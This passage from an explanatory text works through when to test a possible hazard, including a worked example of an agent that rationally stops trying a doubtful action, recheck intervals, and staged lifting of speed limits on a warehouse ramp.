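Waiting can also be worthwhile, since operators can end a delay at any time but can't undo an accident. If $H$ is 50,000 and the chance of oil is 20%, the probe isn't worth running, because the gain is 80 and the cost is 105. If traffic wears the oil away until the chance is 10%, the probe becomes worth running, with a gain of 90 and a cost of 55. Delay helps only if the hazard tends to fade by itself, and the time lost on slow climbs reduces the benefit of waiting.

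### An agent that rationally stops checking

An agent that has tested once and failed has to decide whether to test again. Cohen and colleagues analyze a case in which the best choice is eventually to stop testing permanently.

At each step, their agent chooses between two actions. The familiar action always earns 1/2. The doubtful action earns 0 until some unknown date and 1 ever after. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to the possibility that the date never comes, and a probability of

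$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$$

to its being step $i$. There is thus a 1/4 chance that the doubtful action is good from step 0, a 1/12 chance that it becomes good at step 1, and so on. A reward counts for 90% as much with each step of delay, and the values are scaled so that earning 1/2 forever is worth 0.5.

If the agent tries the doubtful action at step 0 and returns to the familiar one if that fails, the plan is worth

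$$\tfrac14\cdot 1+\tfrac34\cdot 0.9\cdot 0.5=0.5875$$

This beats the 0.5 from never trying, so an early try is worth the risk.

Now suppose the agent tries at step 100 and earns nothing. This rules out every date up to step 100. The later dates had a combined probability of only 1/204, compared with 1/2 for "never", so the agent now gives "never" a probability of 102/103. Even if any date still possible had already arrived, another try would be worth at most

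$$\tfrac{102}{103}\cdot 0.9\cdot 0.5+\tfrac{1}{103}\cdot 1\approx 0.455$$

This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries again. It will miss out if the action becomes good at step 150, but given its beliefs, it is right to judge this too unlikely to justify risking another wasted step.

Under these rewards, a try is worth making only if the chance of success is above 1 in 11 (about 9.1%). A failed try loses the agent one step's reward. If a failed try destroyed the agent, ending all its rewards, the chance of success would have to be above 50%, and even the first try, with its 25% chance, would be a mistake.

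The decision to stop depends just as much on the agent's beliefs about how hazards end. In the example, a long wait without success makes "never" more and more likely. But if oil on a ramp has a 2% chance of disappearing in any given week, and each step is a week, the chance that it has gone passes 9.1% within five weeks of a failed test, so testing again is reasonable. If the operators also think the hazard may be permanent, each failed test makes permanence more likely, and at some point they should stop. Operators should therefore write down why they expect a hazard to end before they choose a date for the next test.

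### Hazards that come back

Even an accurate test shows only whether the hazard existed on the day of the test. A machine may start to drip oil again, or an engineer may move the archive back to shared storage to save money, so the operators need to decide how often to recheck.

If the recheck is a harmless inspection, a short calculation gives a reasonable interval. Let $c$ be the cost of an inspection, $\lambda$ the chance that the hazard returns in any week, and $h$ the average harm from a week of unrestricted use while it is there. With an inspection every $T$ weeks, a returned hazard goes unnoticed for about $T/2$ weeks, so the weekly cost is

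$$\frac{c}{T}+\frac{\lambda\,h\,T}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad T=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda h}}$$

With $c=5$, $\lambda=0.01$ and $h=100$, the best interval between rechecks is about three weeks. If $h$ is 10,000, it is about two days. If each recheck is a dangerous crossing, it adds that risk to the usual cost, which justifies spending a good deal more on an inspection that doesn't cross the constraint.

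A harmless record also proves less when the hazard can return. If the ramp's condition is reliable for only four weeks at a time, the operators can never count more than about 1,000 climbs, because the floor may have been different during earlier ones. With 1,000 climbs, the rule of three can't put the upper bound below 0.3%.

The operators can lift the limit in stages, so that a mistake does less damage while there is still little evidence. They could begin with a padded wall, an attendant and nobody else on the ramp, then remove these protections one at a time. The speed and load should stay the same throughout, so that the earlier climbs still count as evidence about the later ones.

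| Harmless climbs so far | Upper bound on the skid rate | Working time at 50 climbs a day | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Less than a day | The attendant leaves |
| 300 | 1% | 6 days | The padding comes off |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 12 weeks | People may use the ramp again |

A skid rate of 0.1% would still mean a skid every 20 working days, so the count alone doesn't justify the last change. The operators would also need a good friction reading and no sign of slipping. For the clean-up command, the separate copy of the records should be the last protection removed.

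The permission to climb fast should also expire on a set date. If nobody has inspected the ramp by then, the control software should automatically return to 0.5 m/s, because staff in a busy warehouse are more likely to forget an inspection than to cancel one.
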